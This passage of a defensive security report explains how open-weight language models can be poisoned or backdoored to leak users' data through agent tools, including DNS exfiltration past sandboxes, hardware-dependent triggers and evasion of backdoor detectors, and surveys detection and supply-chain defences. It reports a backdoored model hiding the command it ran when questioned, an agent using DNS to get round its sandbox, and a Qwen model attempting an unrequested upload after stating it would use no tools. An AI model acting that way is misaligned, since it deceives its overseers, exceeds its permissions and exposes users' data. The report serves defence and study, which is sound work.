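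The software kept 71.9% of the comments when it extracted text from the pages. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters for length, repetition, language and quality. An attempt on a random page therefore had a 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%, chance of reaching the training data. At that rate, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to place 250 comments. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need about 6,300 successful posts.

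Automated software could reach these totals, but they probably make the attack look too easy. The comments averaged fewer than 40 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. To match that experiment's 420,000 tokens, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments and more than six million attempts on random pages. Nobody has established whether the number of documents or the number of tokens matters more, but the failure of 250 short documents in the agent study suggests that length matters.

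Websites would also stop some of the comments, since many require an account or remove spam. The researchers could not see these checks in saved pages. They also tested only one set of filters, and developers of closed models may use stricter ones.

Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the kind of poison that produces gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims about companies. The attack that needs the fewest documents may therefore be one of the easiest to stop. The prose documents from the agent study might survive better because they read like normal text, but Hu and colleagues added them after the dataset had been filtered, so their study doesn't show how many would have passed the filter.

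### Which open projects are most exposed?

Projects that fine-tune on data from volunteers are probably the most exposed. An attacker may need only 50 to 1,000 examples, depending on the behaviour, and can submit them openly. If 50 examples in a dataset of 10,000 were poisoned, a reviewer who checked 100 at random would have about a 60% chance of seeing none of them. Even a reviewer who saw one might take it for an ordinary mistake.

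Paid contributors can do the same. Tan and colleagues assume that the attacker is a contractor, annotator or dataset supplier, while Muhamed and colleagues list crowd workers and user conversations among the sources of fine-tuning data. After an incident, a company that knows who wrote each example can at least remove everything from one person, but a volunteer project with anonymous contributors may not have the records to do this.

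Shared datasets spread the risk. If the invoices in the public bookkeeping dataset are poisoned, every firm that fine-tunes a model on it could end up with the same backdoor, even if the firm's only mistake was trusting the dataset.

The makers of Olmo, an open model pre-trained on web text, and of FineWeb, a large public dataset of web pages, publish their sources and data-cleaning tools. An attacker can run a poisoned document through the same filters and rewrite it until it passes. Graf and colleagues point out this risk but say that nobody has yet measured how much the extra information helps. Closed developers also train on web text, so secrecy makes an attack harder to plan but doesn't remove the danger. Publishing the data also lets outsiders search it for poison.

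Models for smaller languages may be easier to poison because there is less training text, so an attacker can supply a larger share of it. A larger share would help most with attacks that depend on the proportion of poisoned data, such as spreading a false claim or degrading the model's overall performance. It would matter less for a simple backdoor if success depends on the number of poisoned documents.

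Someone who publishes a finished model or adapter controls the whole training process, so they can use as many poisoned examples as they need without slipping them into anyone else's data. Pallakonda and colleagues studied this kind of attacker, who would have little trouble reaching their threshold of 750 examples, though a volunteer contributor would find it hard. A firm that downloads a compressed copy of a popular model from a stranger is exposed to such an attack even if the original training data was clean.

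### Has anyone done this outside a laboratory?

Carlini and colleagues looked for evidence of real attacks on two image datasets and found none. They searched for websites whose owner and pictures had both changed since the dataset came out. One site in the smaller dataset matched, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. The search covered one method of attack and is now more than three years old, so it can't show whether anyone has poisoned web text or fine-tuning data since.

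The later experiments weren't real attacks either, because the researchers planted the poison themselves. To confirm a real attack, investigators would have to find the poisoned text, show that a developer had trained on it, and show that the trigger worked on the finished model. With most open-weight models, they could do only the last, and only if they already knew the trigger. The first confirmed case may therefore be more likely to come from a project that publishes its training data, even if attackers target other projects just as often.

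## Can a downloaded model be made to leak its user's data?

Researchers have made downloaded models leak their users' data in laboratory tests, but there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a model's weights causing a data theft outside the laboratory. In the tests, an agent program followed instructions in the model's output to read private data and send it out. The weights files contained no malicious code.

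### How can a file of numbers steal data?

A model's weights only produce text, so they can't open a file or contact a server themselves. In an agent, a surrounding program called a harness checks that text for requests to use a tool. If the text contains a request for a client's file, the harness fetches the file and adds it to the model's next input. If the next output contains a request to send an email, the harness sends it.

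The accountancy firm's assistant works like this. A backdoored model could add another request, to email the client's file to a stranger. The harness would probably treat that request like any other, because it is in the right format and comes from the same model.

*Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) describes a model made to leak its user's data as safe to load but malicious to run, because a file format like safetensors doesn't limit the requests the model can generate once it is running.

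The attacker, who controls the weights, can therefore steal data only if the weights produce the request and the harness carries it out. The firm controls the harness and its permissions.

### Ordinary words as a trigger

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, April 2026) tested an attack on people who download a model made for their profession. Zhang and Pei assumed that users would connect the model to web search and to a memory tool, which stores details such as the user's name, location and past conversations. When a question contained certain words, the backdoored model retrieved the stored details, sent them to the attacker's server disguised as a web search, and then answered the question.

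The triggers were combinations of one to five words that people in a field would naturally use, so the attacker would not need to do anything after publishing the model. The researchers chose triggers for people who stream video, people who care for someone with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI.

The researchers fine-tuned three open-weight models of 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters, using 2,500 examples for each trigger along with ordinary examples. In tests with 1,000 triggered questions per setting, the models read the memory and then contacted the attacker's server 94.3% to 98.8% of the time. On 5,000 general questions, one-word triggers set off the theft by mistake about 1% of the time, and longer triggers at most 0.3%. Such mistakes might be more common among the intended victims, who use the trigger words more often than the general public does. The models' scores on a standard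 conversation test fell by less than 1%.

The attacker's server could also send back text that led the assistant to ask the user for more details. Zhang and Pei tested this against NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, two filters that check retrieved text for malicious instructions. Replies that openly asked for personal details got past NeMo Guardrails 40.3% of the time and LLM Guard 27.1% of the time. When a specially trained model turned the request into factual-sounding hints, the rates rose to 86.7% and 81.2%. Neither filter inspected outgoing requests, so they could not have stopped the original theft.

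The study estimates that five rounds of this would reveal about 7.8 of a user's ten personal details if the user always cooperated. If the chance of cooperation is 25% in each round, the estimate falls to about 0.8. The researchers calculated these figures from the single-round results and did not observe real conversations. The formula printed in the paper also gives lower totals than the paper reports.

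### A backdoor that waits for tools

In the October 2026 study by Haryati and Zychlinski of the software company JFrog, the model acted on the first turn of a conversation, whatever the user wrote, if it had access to a shell (a tool that runs commands on the computer). A firm that first tried the model as an ordinary chatbot, without shell access, would have seen nothing wrong.

The researchers started with a compressed version of the open-weight Qwen3-8B and trained an adapter on 1,847 examples, which took about three hours on one Apple computer. In some examples, a shell was available and the model's response included a command that sent a secret to the attacker. Others had no shell, or began in the middle of a conversation, and contained only normal answers, so the model also learned when not to send the secret. The secret was a fake API key, stored in the settings where agents often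 keep real ones.

The main test combined five ways of formatting tool requests with nine setups. The model did what the researchers intended in all 45 combinations, which meant sending the key out in 25 of them. In the other 20, the setup made a leak impossible, for example because there was no shell, no key or no network. The original Qwen model, without the adapter, never tried to send the key out in 24 tests.

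Many firms run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access. In a stricter test, the researchers blocked all traffic from the sandbox except DNS, the system that translates website names into internet addresses. The key still leaked through DNS lookups in five of six request formats. Operators often leave these lookups on because an agent needs them to install packages or reach approved sites.

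Other systems have had the same gap. Haryati and Zychlinski cite earlier demonstrations in the sandboxes of ChatGPT and an Amazon service. They also cite an OpenAI research agent that used DNS to get around its sandbox's restrictions, although nobody had trained it to be malicious.

The researchers then allowed lookups only for approved names. The model still tried to send the key, but the key never reached the attacker. The refused lookups stayed in the sandbox operator's log, where someone could have noticed them. The researchers also tried four written instructions not to run such commands, each in five formats, but the model ran the command all 20 times. When they asked it afterwards what it had run, it did not reveal the command in any of ten trials.

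The adapter did not visibly harm the model's other work. The model passed all 12 chat and coding tasks with the adapter and 11 without it. Twelve tasks are too few to detect a small decline, but a user would probably not notice one either.

The trigger was less reliable when the researchers changed how they told the model about its tools. In 30 further tests with different system prompts, the model ran the command only six times. Five of those were in the standard format, in which the harness supplies a list of tools separately from the prompt. In most of the other tests, the prompt did not describe a shell in the format being tested. A working harness has to give the model a description of its tools, so these failures would offer little protection in practice. The study tested only one model, with six opening messages, so other models might learn the behaviour less well.

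The security company ProjectDiscovery built a similar backdoor that month with a more conventional trigger, a certain phrase. *How abliterated models can get you pwned* describes a model with 7 billion parameters that steals a project's credentials through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, when the phrase appears. Haryati and Zychlinski report that the training cost less than $50. In Microsoft's *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and models can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code.

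### The same weights on two machines

In November 2026, the security company CertiK showed that identical weights can behave differently on different hardware. In *Weight2Shell* (2026), its researchers typed the same greeting into Codex twice. When the model ran on a Mac, Codex opened the Calculator app. When it ran on a server with an NVIDIA A100 processor, Codex only replied politely. The weights files on the two machines had matching hashes, and the model contained no instruction to check which machine it was on.

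The difference came from how computers handle extremely small numbers. The model stored its weights in a 16-bit format whose normal range stops at 2^−126. The format can represent smaller numbers, down to 2^−133, but some systems treat them as zero. CertiK took 4,096 numbers, each either 2^−130 or −2^−130, and doubled them on both machines. The NVIDIA server gave the correct answer every time, and the Mac gave zero every time.

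Normally this makes no difference to a model's answers. But repeated multiplication can make a tiny number large enough to affect the result, while zero stays zero. CertiK first trained the model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 14 billion parameters, to request the tool. It then trained a part of the model to suppress that request, using a signal that depended on very small numbers. On the NVIDIA server, the signal survived and the model answered without requesting the tool. On the Mac, the signal became zero, so nothing suppressed the request.

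CertiK used the same principle to make a model answer, on one machine, requests it would normally refuse, according to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026).

The accountancy firm might test a model on a rented NVIDIA server and then run the model on its office Macs. Its tests could include the exact greeting that sets off the backdoor and still find nothing. CertiK recommends testing a model on the system where it will run. CertiK also found that the inference software can matter as well as the hardware, so a firm might have to repeat the tests after an update.

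Opening Calculator is harmless, and CertiK had given Codex permission to run commands on both machines. But with the same permission, a different command could have copied a file. Backdoors can also target hardware other than the Mac. In June, *FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) had reported backdoors in a smaller Qwen model that could target NVIDIA, Google, Amazon or Alibaba processors. One made the model write code with exploitable flaws, but only on the chosen type of processor.

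The backdoors differ mainly in what triggers them. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda and colleagues), which is in the table, a date triggered the agents' backdoor.

| Study | Parameters | What sets it off | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Pei | 7–20 billion | Ordinary words in a question | Sent stored personal details |
| Haryati and Zychlinski | 8 billion | A shell on the first turn | Sent a fake API key |
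| Pallakonda and colleagues | 4 billion | The computer's date reaching a chosen year | Sent credentials |
| ProjectDiscovery | 7 billion | A phrase in the user's message | Sent a project's credentials |
| CertiK | 14 billion | The type of machine | Opened Calculator |

### Can a model be made to memorise private training data?

An attacker can also steal a firm's fine-tuning data, even if the finished model has no tools. Li and colleagues used malicious code to do this, but that isn't always necessary. Haryati and Zychlinski cite 2024 work by Feng and Tramèr, who found that an attacker can tamper with a base model so that it captures the data of people who fine-tune it later.

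Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, found a way to make a model memorise a secret the attacker has never seen. Suppose the accountancy firm fine-tunes a model on client forms that contain tax numbers. The attacker knows the layout of the form but not the numbers, so they add copies of the form with made-up numbers and arrange the training so that the model learns to assign those numbers a low probability.

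Training works by reducing the loss, which is high when the model finds a text unlikely. In the most direct version of the attack, the training minimises

*L*(total) = *L*(real data) − *α* × *L*(made-up forms)

where *α* sets the strength of the attack. The minus sign rewards the model for a high loss on the made-up forms. Normally a model could do fairly well by learning what tax numbers look like in general. Here that would also make the made-up numbers seem likely, so the model has to memorise the real one. The attacker can later enter the beginning of the form and have the model complete it.

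The attack raised the probability that a model would produce the secret from 0.01–0.04 to 0.7–0.92. In the best case, it extracted every targeted secret. This version requires the attacker to control how the training runs. An attacker who can only contribute data can instead write the made-up forms so that ordinary training has a similar effect. That version extracted up to 86% of secrets from language models.

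The researchers also tried differential privacy, a defence that limits the influence of each training example and adds random noise. It stopped the models from producing the secrets. But the attacker could still try possible values and use the loss to work out which one the model had been trained on. This attack requires a service that reveals the loss, which an ordinary chat page does not. Adding enough noise to stop this attack made the models much less useful.

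The attackers that Al Mamun and colleagues describe all take part in training the victim's model. They control how the training runs, contribute data, or belong to a group of organisations that train a model together. Someone who only publishes a base model does none of these things, so the study is more relevant to a firm that adds a stranger's dataset to its own records than to one that only downloads a stranger's model. In either case, as in Li and colleagues' attack, the attacker must also be able to query the finished model.

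### How would an attacker get people to use the model?

A backdoored model is useless to an attacker until someone connects it to valuable data. An outsider can't easily change the original developer's weights, so an attacker is more likely to publish an altered version that offers something extra, such as knowledge of a profession.

ProjectDiscovery thinks people most often download altered weights without checking them because they want a model that no longer refuses requests. People already make such versions of most popular open models, so an attacker's version would not look suspicious. But someone who wants an uncensored chatbot may never connect it to company files. An attacker who wants credentials would do better to offer a coding model, because programmers routinely let coding agents run commands.

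The attack also depends on the victim's permissions. The backdoor in *Model-as-a-Trojan* works only if the harness runs the model's first command without human approval, a secret is accessible, and lookups can reach the public internet. Haryati and Zychlinski think this combination is common. Short-lived keys with narrow permissions would reduce what the attacker gains.

### Has this happened outside a laboratory?

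Attackers have published malicious models, but in the best-documented cases the weights were harmless. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a 26 November scan of nearly 3.3 million public model repositories that found five malicious models from two sources. The attackers put instructions in the chat template, a small program in the model file that arranges each conversation into the text the model reads.

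In one group of models, a phrase in the user's message made the template add a fake instruction for an agent to download and run a script. The other group, two models advertised as uncensored, had a Windows remote-access program hidden at the end of the file. Their template added an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would start the program if the user ran it. Users would not have seen the added instructions in their chat window.

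The "victims" in the title are the five models' 2,428 downloads, not people known to have lost data. The attackers didn't activate the templates in the two uncensored models until the day of the scan, so people with earlier copies had the hidden program but not the instruction to start it. These attacks are easier to find than a backdoor in the weights, because a person can read a template and a program can spot extra data at the end of a file.

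Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, is a more ambiguous case. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October 2026, reports that the model tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing during a security test. It had just written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. The task was to write a rule to detect malware, which did not require an upload. Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection, and the file held only a short test string.

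A deliberate backdoor would have been serious because the model had more than three million downloads on Hugging Face (Cornelißen, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, 2026), but Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that outside researchers thought a quirk of training more likely. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) describes Cohere as a rival of Alibaba, which is a reason to want independent tests.

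*Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), from the security company Check Point, describes replaying the incident 64 times. According to Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, each replay began partway through the upload command, just before the destination. The model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. An attacker who wanted the data would probably have trained the model to use one working address, so this is evidence against a simple backdoor. But the replays began after the model had started writing the upload command, so they don't show why it did so or how often it would.

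Cohere put the rate at fewer than one call in 100,000, and a repeat of the same task produced a normal answer. If that rate held elsewhere, an agent making 1,000 calls a day would attempt such an upload at most about once every 100 days, so a short trial would probably miss it. Wes concludes that the evidence points to an unsafe action but does not prove a backdoor, and advises against giving the model broad autonomy until someone investigates further. An upload of client files would harm the accountancy firm whether or not anyone had planned it.

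## Can a poisoned model be detected before it is used?

A poisoned model can sometimes be detected before it is used. In laboratory tests, the best scanner detected most models with a simple backdoor, but every method misses some kinds of poisoning, so a pass doesn't prove that a model is clean. None of the main methods needs the training data, which developers of open-weight models rarely publish.

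### Why is a backdoor hard to find?

A tester who knew the trigger could confirm a backdoor with a few questions, but otherwise has to search for it. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 125 trillion three-token phrases, and trying 1,000 of them per second would take about 4,000 years. The trigger also may not be a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks set off by fine-tuning the model, or by fragments spread over a conversation. CertiK's backdoor depended on the type of computer.

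Ordinary benchmarks are little help in detecting a poisoned model. *ToxScreen* trained about 800 backdoored models, and their average accuracy on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of that of models given the same training without the poison. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, moved by up to 10%. But detecting that change required a clean version of the model for comparison, and someone who downloads a model doesn't know what the clean version would have scored.

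It can also be hard to say what counts as a backdoor. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, gives the example of a model that answers in Spanish when a message starts with an instruction to do so. Inside the model, this harmless response to a phrase may look much like a backdoor. The researchers, who also worked on *ToxScreen*, conclude that testers must know which harm they are looking for, or they will get many false alarms.

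### Recovering a trigger from the model's memory

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tried to avoid that requirement. Their scanner needs only the model's files, and it relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. The researchers give the model the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue writing. They repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. Many of the continuations reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.

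The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the continuations and puts short pieces of them in front of ordinary questions. A piece is suspicious if the model processes it almost separately from the question, gives its answer an unusually high probability, and answers differently from usual. The scanner tries the ten most suspicious pieces on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

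The scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88%) whose backdoor made them repeat a fixed sentence, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. It didn't always need the exact trigger, because part of one often sets off the backdoor. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. When the scanner missed a fixed-sentence backdoor, the trigger either didn't stand out among the recurring strings or ranked too low to reach the final step.

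The insecure-code result depended on knowing what harm to look for, because in the last step the researchers used a program that finds security flaws in code. That program would not help a tester whose model had a different hidden behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also says that the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

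Outside tests have been less encouraging. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) ran the released scanner on four models with trigger phrases and detected two. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence that a model backdoored for that study had memorised its poisoned examples. The samples are very small, but they suggest the 88% may not hold for backdoors that other people train.

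### Searching for a known harm

*ToxScreen* assumes that the tester has the weights and knows which harmful behaviour to look for, such as answering dangerous requests when a trigger phrase is present. The simplest search added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the harmful behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

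A real search would be harder because the researchers had put the planted trigger on the list of candidates and inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger worked. A tester could try every token in a vocabulary, but not every phrase. Ranking first is also weak evidence that a token is the trigger when other tokens do nearly as well. One model was supposed to label harmful requests as safe only when the trigger was present, but 97% of random tokens had the same effect. In another model, the planted trigger ranked 345th.

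More sophisticated searches that repeatedly adjust a phrase to make the harmful behaviour more likely found ordinary jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. The researchers could filter out many of these jailbreaks by measuring how an input changes the link between the model's weights and the behaviour. Hughes and colleagues report that a search using this measurement recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

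*ToxScreen* suggests treating a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak as suspicious, even if nobody finds a trigger. This is a weak sign for open-weight models, because some of them refuse very little anyway.

Triggers based on meaning can be easier to find by chance. One model learned to misbehave when a prompt mentioned a particular US president, and it also reacted to other presidents up to 97% of the time. But Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a model's internal activity, and their attempts succeeded only with simple backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

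### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Many models on Hugging Face are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. A tester who has both can subtract one set of weights from the other and study what changed. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several ways of doing this on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. They planted five backdoors, one of which made the model bring up whales after a trigger.

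The researchers' best method finds the main directions in which the weights changed and translates them into words. For the whale backdoor, the top word was "whale". The researchers trained one backdoor in two ways and made an evasive version of each model, which gave 12 settings in all. In 11 of them, the method ranked a telltale word in its top ten.

This doesn't mean that the method would detect 11 of 12 poisoned models in practice, because the researchers knew which words to look for. A real tester would have to decide whether anything on the list was suspicious, and a harmless model fine-tuned on marine biology might also produce "whale". When the researchers trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, the words they were looking for mostly disappeared. But for the backdoor that switched off refusals, the controls produced those words too, so the method had partly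 detected the fine-tuning itself.

Poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, but in Souly and colleagues' experiments, fewer than 100 in 100,000 were enough to plant a backdoor. The traces of so few examples might be lost among the changes from legitimate training.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a test that looks for a backdoor's trigger rather than the behaviour it causes. The test needs the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it, but never runs the suspect model. It ranks every token in the vocabulary by how much more strongly the suspect model's changed weights respond to it than those of the clean versions do. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, and an adjusted version of the test flagged none of six clean models. However, these models had fewer than 400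 million parameters, and Khilar notes that TrojAI, a US government research programme, concluded that weight analysis works much less well on large, complex models.

A tester who doesn't know the exact base model can use another public model instead. Haselhorst and colleagues train one to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The imitation doesn't learn the hidden behaviour from these prompts, so the two models differ most on prompts at or near the trigger. In tests on eight backdoored models, ranking prompts by this difference placed those on topics related to the trigger far above chance. But the researchers had deliberately included a few topics close to the triggers, and a tester with a narrower set of prompts might miss those topics.

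### Finding poison that has no trigger phrase

An attacker can also tie the hidden behaviour to a type of task. For example, a poisoned model might recommend the same supplier whenever someone asks it to compare accounting software. Sun and colleagues designed a test for this that needs only the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its base model, plus a list of tasks an attacker might have chosen.

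The test compares how a fine-tuned model and its base model continue prompts from 141 tasks and selects the three tasks on which they differ most. It then collects 90 responses per task from each model. The test flags the fine-tuned model if some phrase appears in at least 60% of its responses and in none of the base model's.

The test named the poisoned task in 56 of 108 Llama models and 61 of 108 Qwen models. Many of the misses were attacks that had barely worked. The test found 45 of the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their responses. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, which had learned to write "make sure" often.

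The test's results depend heavily on its list of tasks. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the test passed 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. When it checked all 141 tasks for repeated phrases, instead of only three, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. Microsoft's scanner caught none of 18 models poisoned in this way, because they had no trigger phrase to recover.

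| Test | What the tester needs | What it found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights | 36 of 41 fixed-sentence backdoors | 0 of 13 |
| *ToxScreen*, token search | Weights and the harm to look for | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | No overall rate |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Weights of the model and its base | Telltale word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | Gives no verdict |
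| Khilar | Both sets of weights and about five clean fine-tunes | Part of the trigger in 14 of 14 cases | 0 of 6 |
| Sun and colleagues | Outputs of the model and its base, and a list of tasks | Poisoned task in 117 of 216 models | 1 of 30 |

### How often would a flagged model really be poisoned?

If poisoned models are rare, most flagged models will be clean, even with a fairly accurate test. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 is poisoned, and that a test catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If a registry tested 100,000 models, it would get these results:

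| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models, or about 1.8%, would be poisoned. The test would still be useful, because a model that passed would have about a 1 in 9,500 chance of being poisoned, down from 1 in 1,000. A firm choosing between several models could avoid the flagged ones, but a registry would have to investigate thousands of innocent developers or label their models as suspicious.

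If the test wrongly flagged only 0.1% of clean models, nearly half of the flagged models would be poisoned. Nobody has shown that a detector is this accurate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would have to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no false alarms in 13 models, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%.

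The figure of 1 in 1,000 is also only an assumption. The November scan of Hugging Face can't confirm it, because that scan found malicious chat templates rather than poisoned weights.

If a test recovers a suspected trigger, someone can try it and see whether the model misbehaves, which would clear many wrongly flagged models with little effort. It is harder to clear a model when a test shows only that its weights or answers look unusual.

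A firm could also try to remove a backdoor without finding it first. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that ordinary safety training does not reliably do this. One specialised method improved removal when the trigger was unknown, but only in the models its researchers tested.

### What do signatures and records of origin prove?

A firm can also check where a model came from. It can compare the file's hash with the published one, but someone who takes over the publisher's account may be able to replace both. A digital signature is harder to fake because it requires a private key, which the publisher can keep separately from the account. A provenance record lists the base model, data and training steps that produced the model, and the publisher can sign it too.

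Checksums and signatures can reveal that someone changed a file after the publisher signed it, but not whether the training data was clean. If a developer unknowingly trains on 250 poisoned documents, the checksum will match, the signature will be valid, and the record of origin may be accurate. An attacker can also sign a poisoned model under their own name. Even a trusted publisher's signature can be misleading, as when LiteLLM's release system signed the malicious version in October.

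The accountancy firm can't use the original developer's checksum to verify a stranger's compressed copy, because compression changes the file. The firm would be safer if it downloaded the original, checked it and compressed it on its own computer.

Records of origin still help testers because they identify the base model, which the comparison methods need. If someone later discovers poison in a public dataset, the records can also show which models were trained on it. Without these records, a firm might never learn that its model was affected.

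### Does openness help testers more than attackers?

Anyone can examine open weights, and researchers can check one another's detectors, as Sun and colleagues did with Microsoft's scanner. That scanner needs the model's files, so it does not work on a closed model. Tests that use only outputs are possible in principle, but Sun and colleagues' test also needs the base model, which a closed developer may not offer. A closed developer has the weights and the training data, so it could run better tests than any outsider, but its customers can't check whether it did.

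Attackers can also use a published detector to train models that evade it. Khilar trained eight models to keep their backdoors while lowering their scores on one such detector. The detector then missed the trigger in all eight, although the backdoors still worked every time and the models were just as accurate on ordinary questions.

Petrowitsch and colleagues found that different tricks defeat different tests. When they trained the whale model to avoid whale-related words on ordinary prompts, "whale" and similar words fell from first place to 8,582nd in a comparison of the models' outputs but still ranked first in the comparison of weights. When they rearranged the model's internal units without changing its answers, the words fell to 101st in the comparison of weights but stayed first in the comparison of outputs. The researchers recommend using both kinds of test, though an attacker could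 presumably combine the tricks.

Hiding a backdoor sometimes weakens it. Haselhorst and colleagues could not hide theirs from their own test without making it less effective. *ToxScreen* trained backdoored models to behave like clean ones when the trigger was absent. This cut the average success rate of backdoors designed to suppress refusals from about 39% to 9%. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers still worked about 68% of the time, excluding one model that the training ruined.

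No detector can catch every backdoor. Mathematicians have proved that certain types of network can contain backdoors that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the weights. According to Khilar, these proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Someone who only contributes poisoned data has less control, and some theoretical work suggests that testers can reconstruct a trigger if a model was able to learn it from data.

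Open weights therefore probably help testers most when a well-meaning developer has trained on poisoned data. Whoever supplied the data can test the attack on other models but can't keep adjusting the finished one until it gets past the detectors. A stranger who uploads an altered copy can run every published detector first and release only a version that passes. So if the accountancy firm scans the original developer's weights and a stranger's "uncensored" version, and both pass, it has more reason to trust the original.

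## How can an open model be run without exposing data, and would a closed service be safer?

An owner can run an open model without exposing data by controlling who can reach the server, what the server can send out and what the model's tools can do. A closed service would probably be safer for a small firm that has nobody to maintain a server, but the firm would have to trust the provider with its data. Either way, the firm has to protect the software and accounts that connect the model to its files.

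### Choosing the model file

The accountancy firm should download the original developer's weights in a format that can't contain code, such as safetensors. The format stops attacks that use doctored pickle files, and using the developer's own weights avoids altered copies, where a stranger could most easily hide a backdoor. The main drawback is that the firm has fewer models to choose from, because many new ones come with custom code that it would have to refuse or get someone to review.

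Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* explains why custom code is risky even if it uses only standard machine-learning software. Training a model across several computers requires functions that read files and send data over a network. An attacker could combine these functions to steal credentials or training data.

The original weights may still have a backdoor if the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data, and screening may miss it. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, its March 2026 edition of the Australian-led guidance, New Zealand's NCSC recommends reputable sources but tells organisations to treat everything from the web as untrusted. The firm should therefore assume that the model may misbehave and set up the rest of the system accordingly.

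### Fixing package versions

If the firm's server always installs the newest version of a package, it can pick up malicious code minutes after an attacker publishes it. A lock file prevents this by listing the exact version of every package and a hash of its contents. PyPI warns that listing versions without hashes is not secure. According to Willison (2026), PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, which makes old versions harder to tamper with.

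A lock file also protects against code that becomes dangerous after someone has reviewed it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a script requested a package without specifying a version. The package was harmless or did not yet exist at the time of review, and the attacker published a malicious version later. Reviewing the script again would not have helped, because it never changed. Specifying a version would have taken its author almost no effort.

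The firm still has to update its lock file from time to time, and a new version may be malicious. The firm can reduce this risk with a cooldown, a setting that refuses packages published too recently. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which thieves used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases, including the March versions of LiteLLM. Half of the releases were online for about three hours or less. A one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41. Cooldowns of three and seven days would each have kept out 40, because every release with a known removal time was gone within two and a half days.

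All of these attacks were discovered, so the results provide little evidence about malware that stays hidden for weeks. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) predicts that patient attackers will start delaying their malware as cooldowns become common. For now, cooldowns suit these attacks because, as Google finds, malicious open-source packages are often discovered much faster than traditional supply-chain attacks.

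Checking how someone published a release works less well. pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages, has an optional setting that blocks any release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one had. Santos-Grueiro found that this setting would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases. It also blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages, 14 of them because of a single genuine security fix.

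### Limiting who can reach the server

The firm should require a login and set a firewall to accept connections only from its own computers. These measures keep strangers from using the model, reading files through it or exploiting a flaw such as Ollama's memory leak. They take some time to set up, and staff who work from home will need a secure connection to the firm's network.

The firm needs the firewall as well as the login, because the login may be faulty, as LiteLLM's key check was. A firewall would have stopped outsiders from reaching the faulty code.

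Neither measure protects the firm from a supplier's invoice that contains instructions for the model, because staff bring the invoice in themselves. An intruder who has taken over an employee's computer can also get past both. New Zealand's NCSC recommends dividing the network into segments, so that a break-in on one machine doesn't automatically give access to the AI server.

### Restricting outgoing traffic

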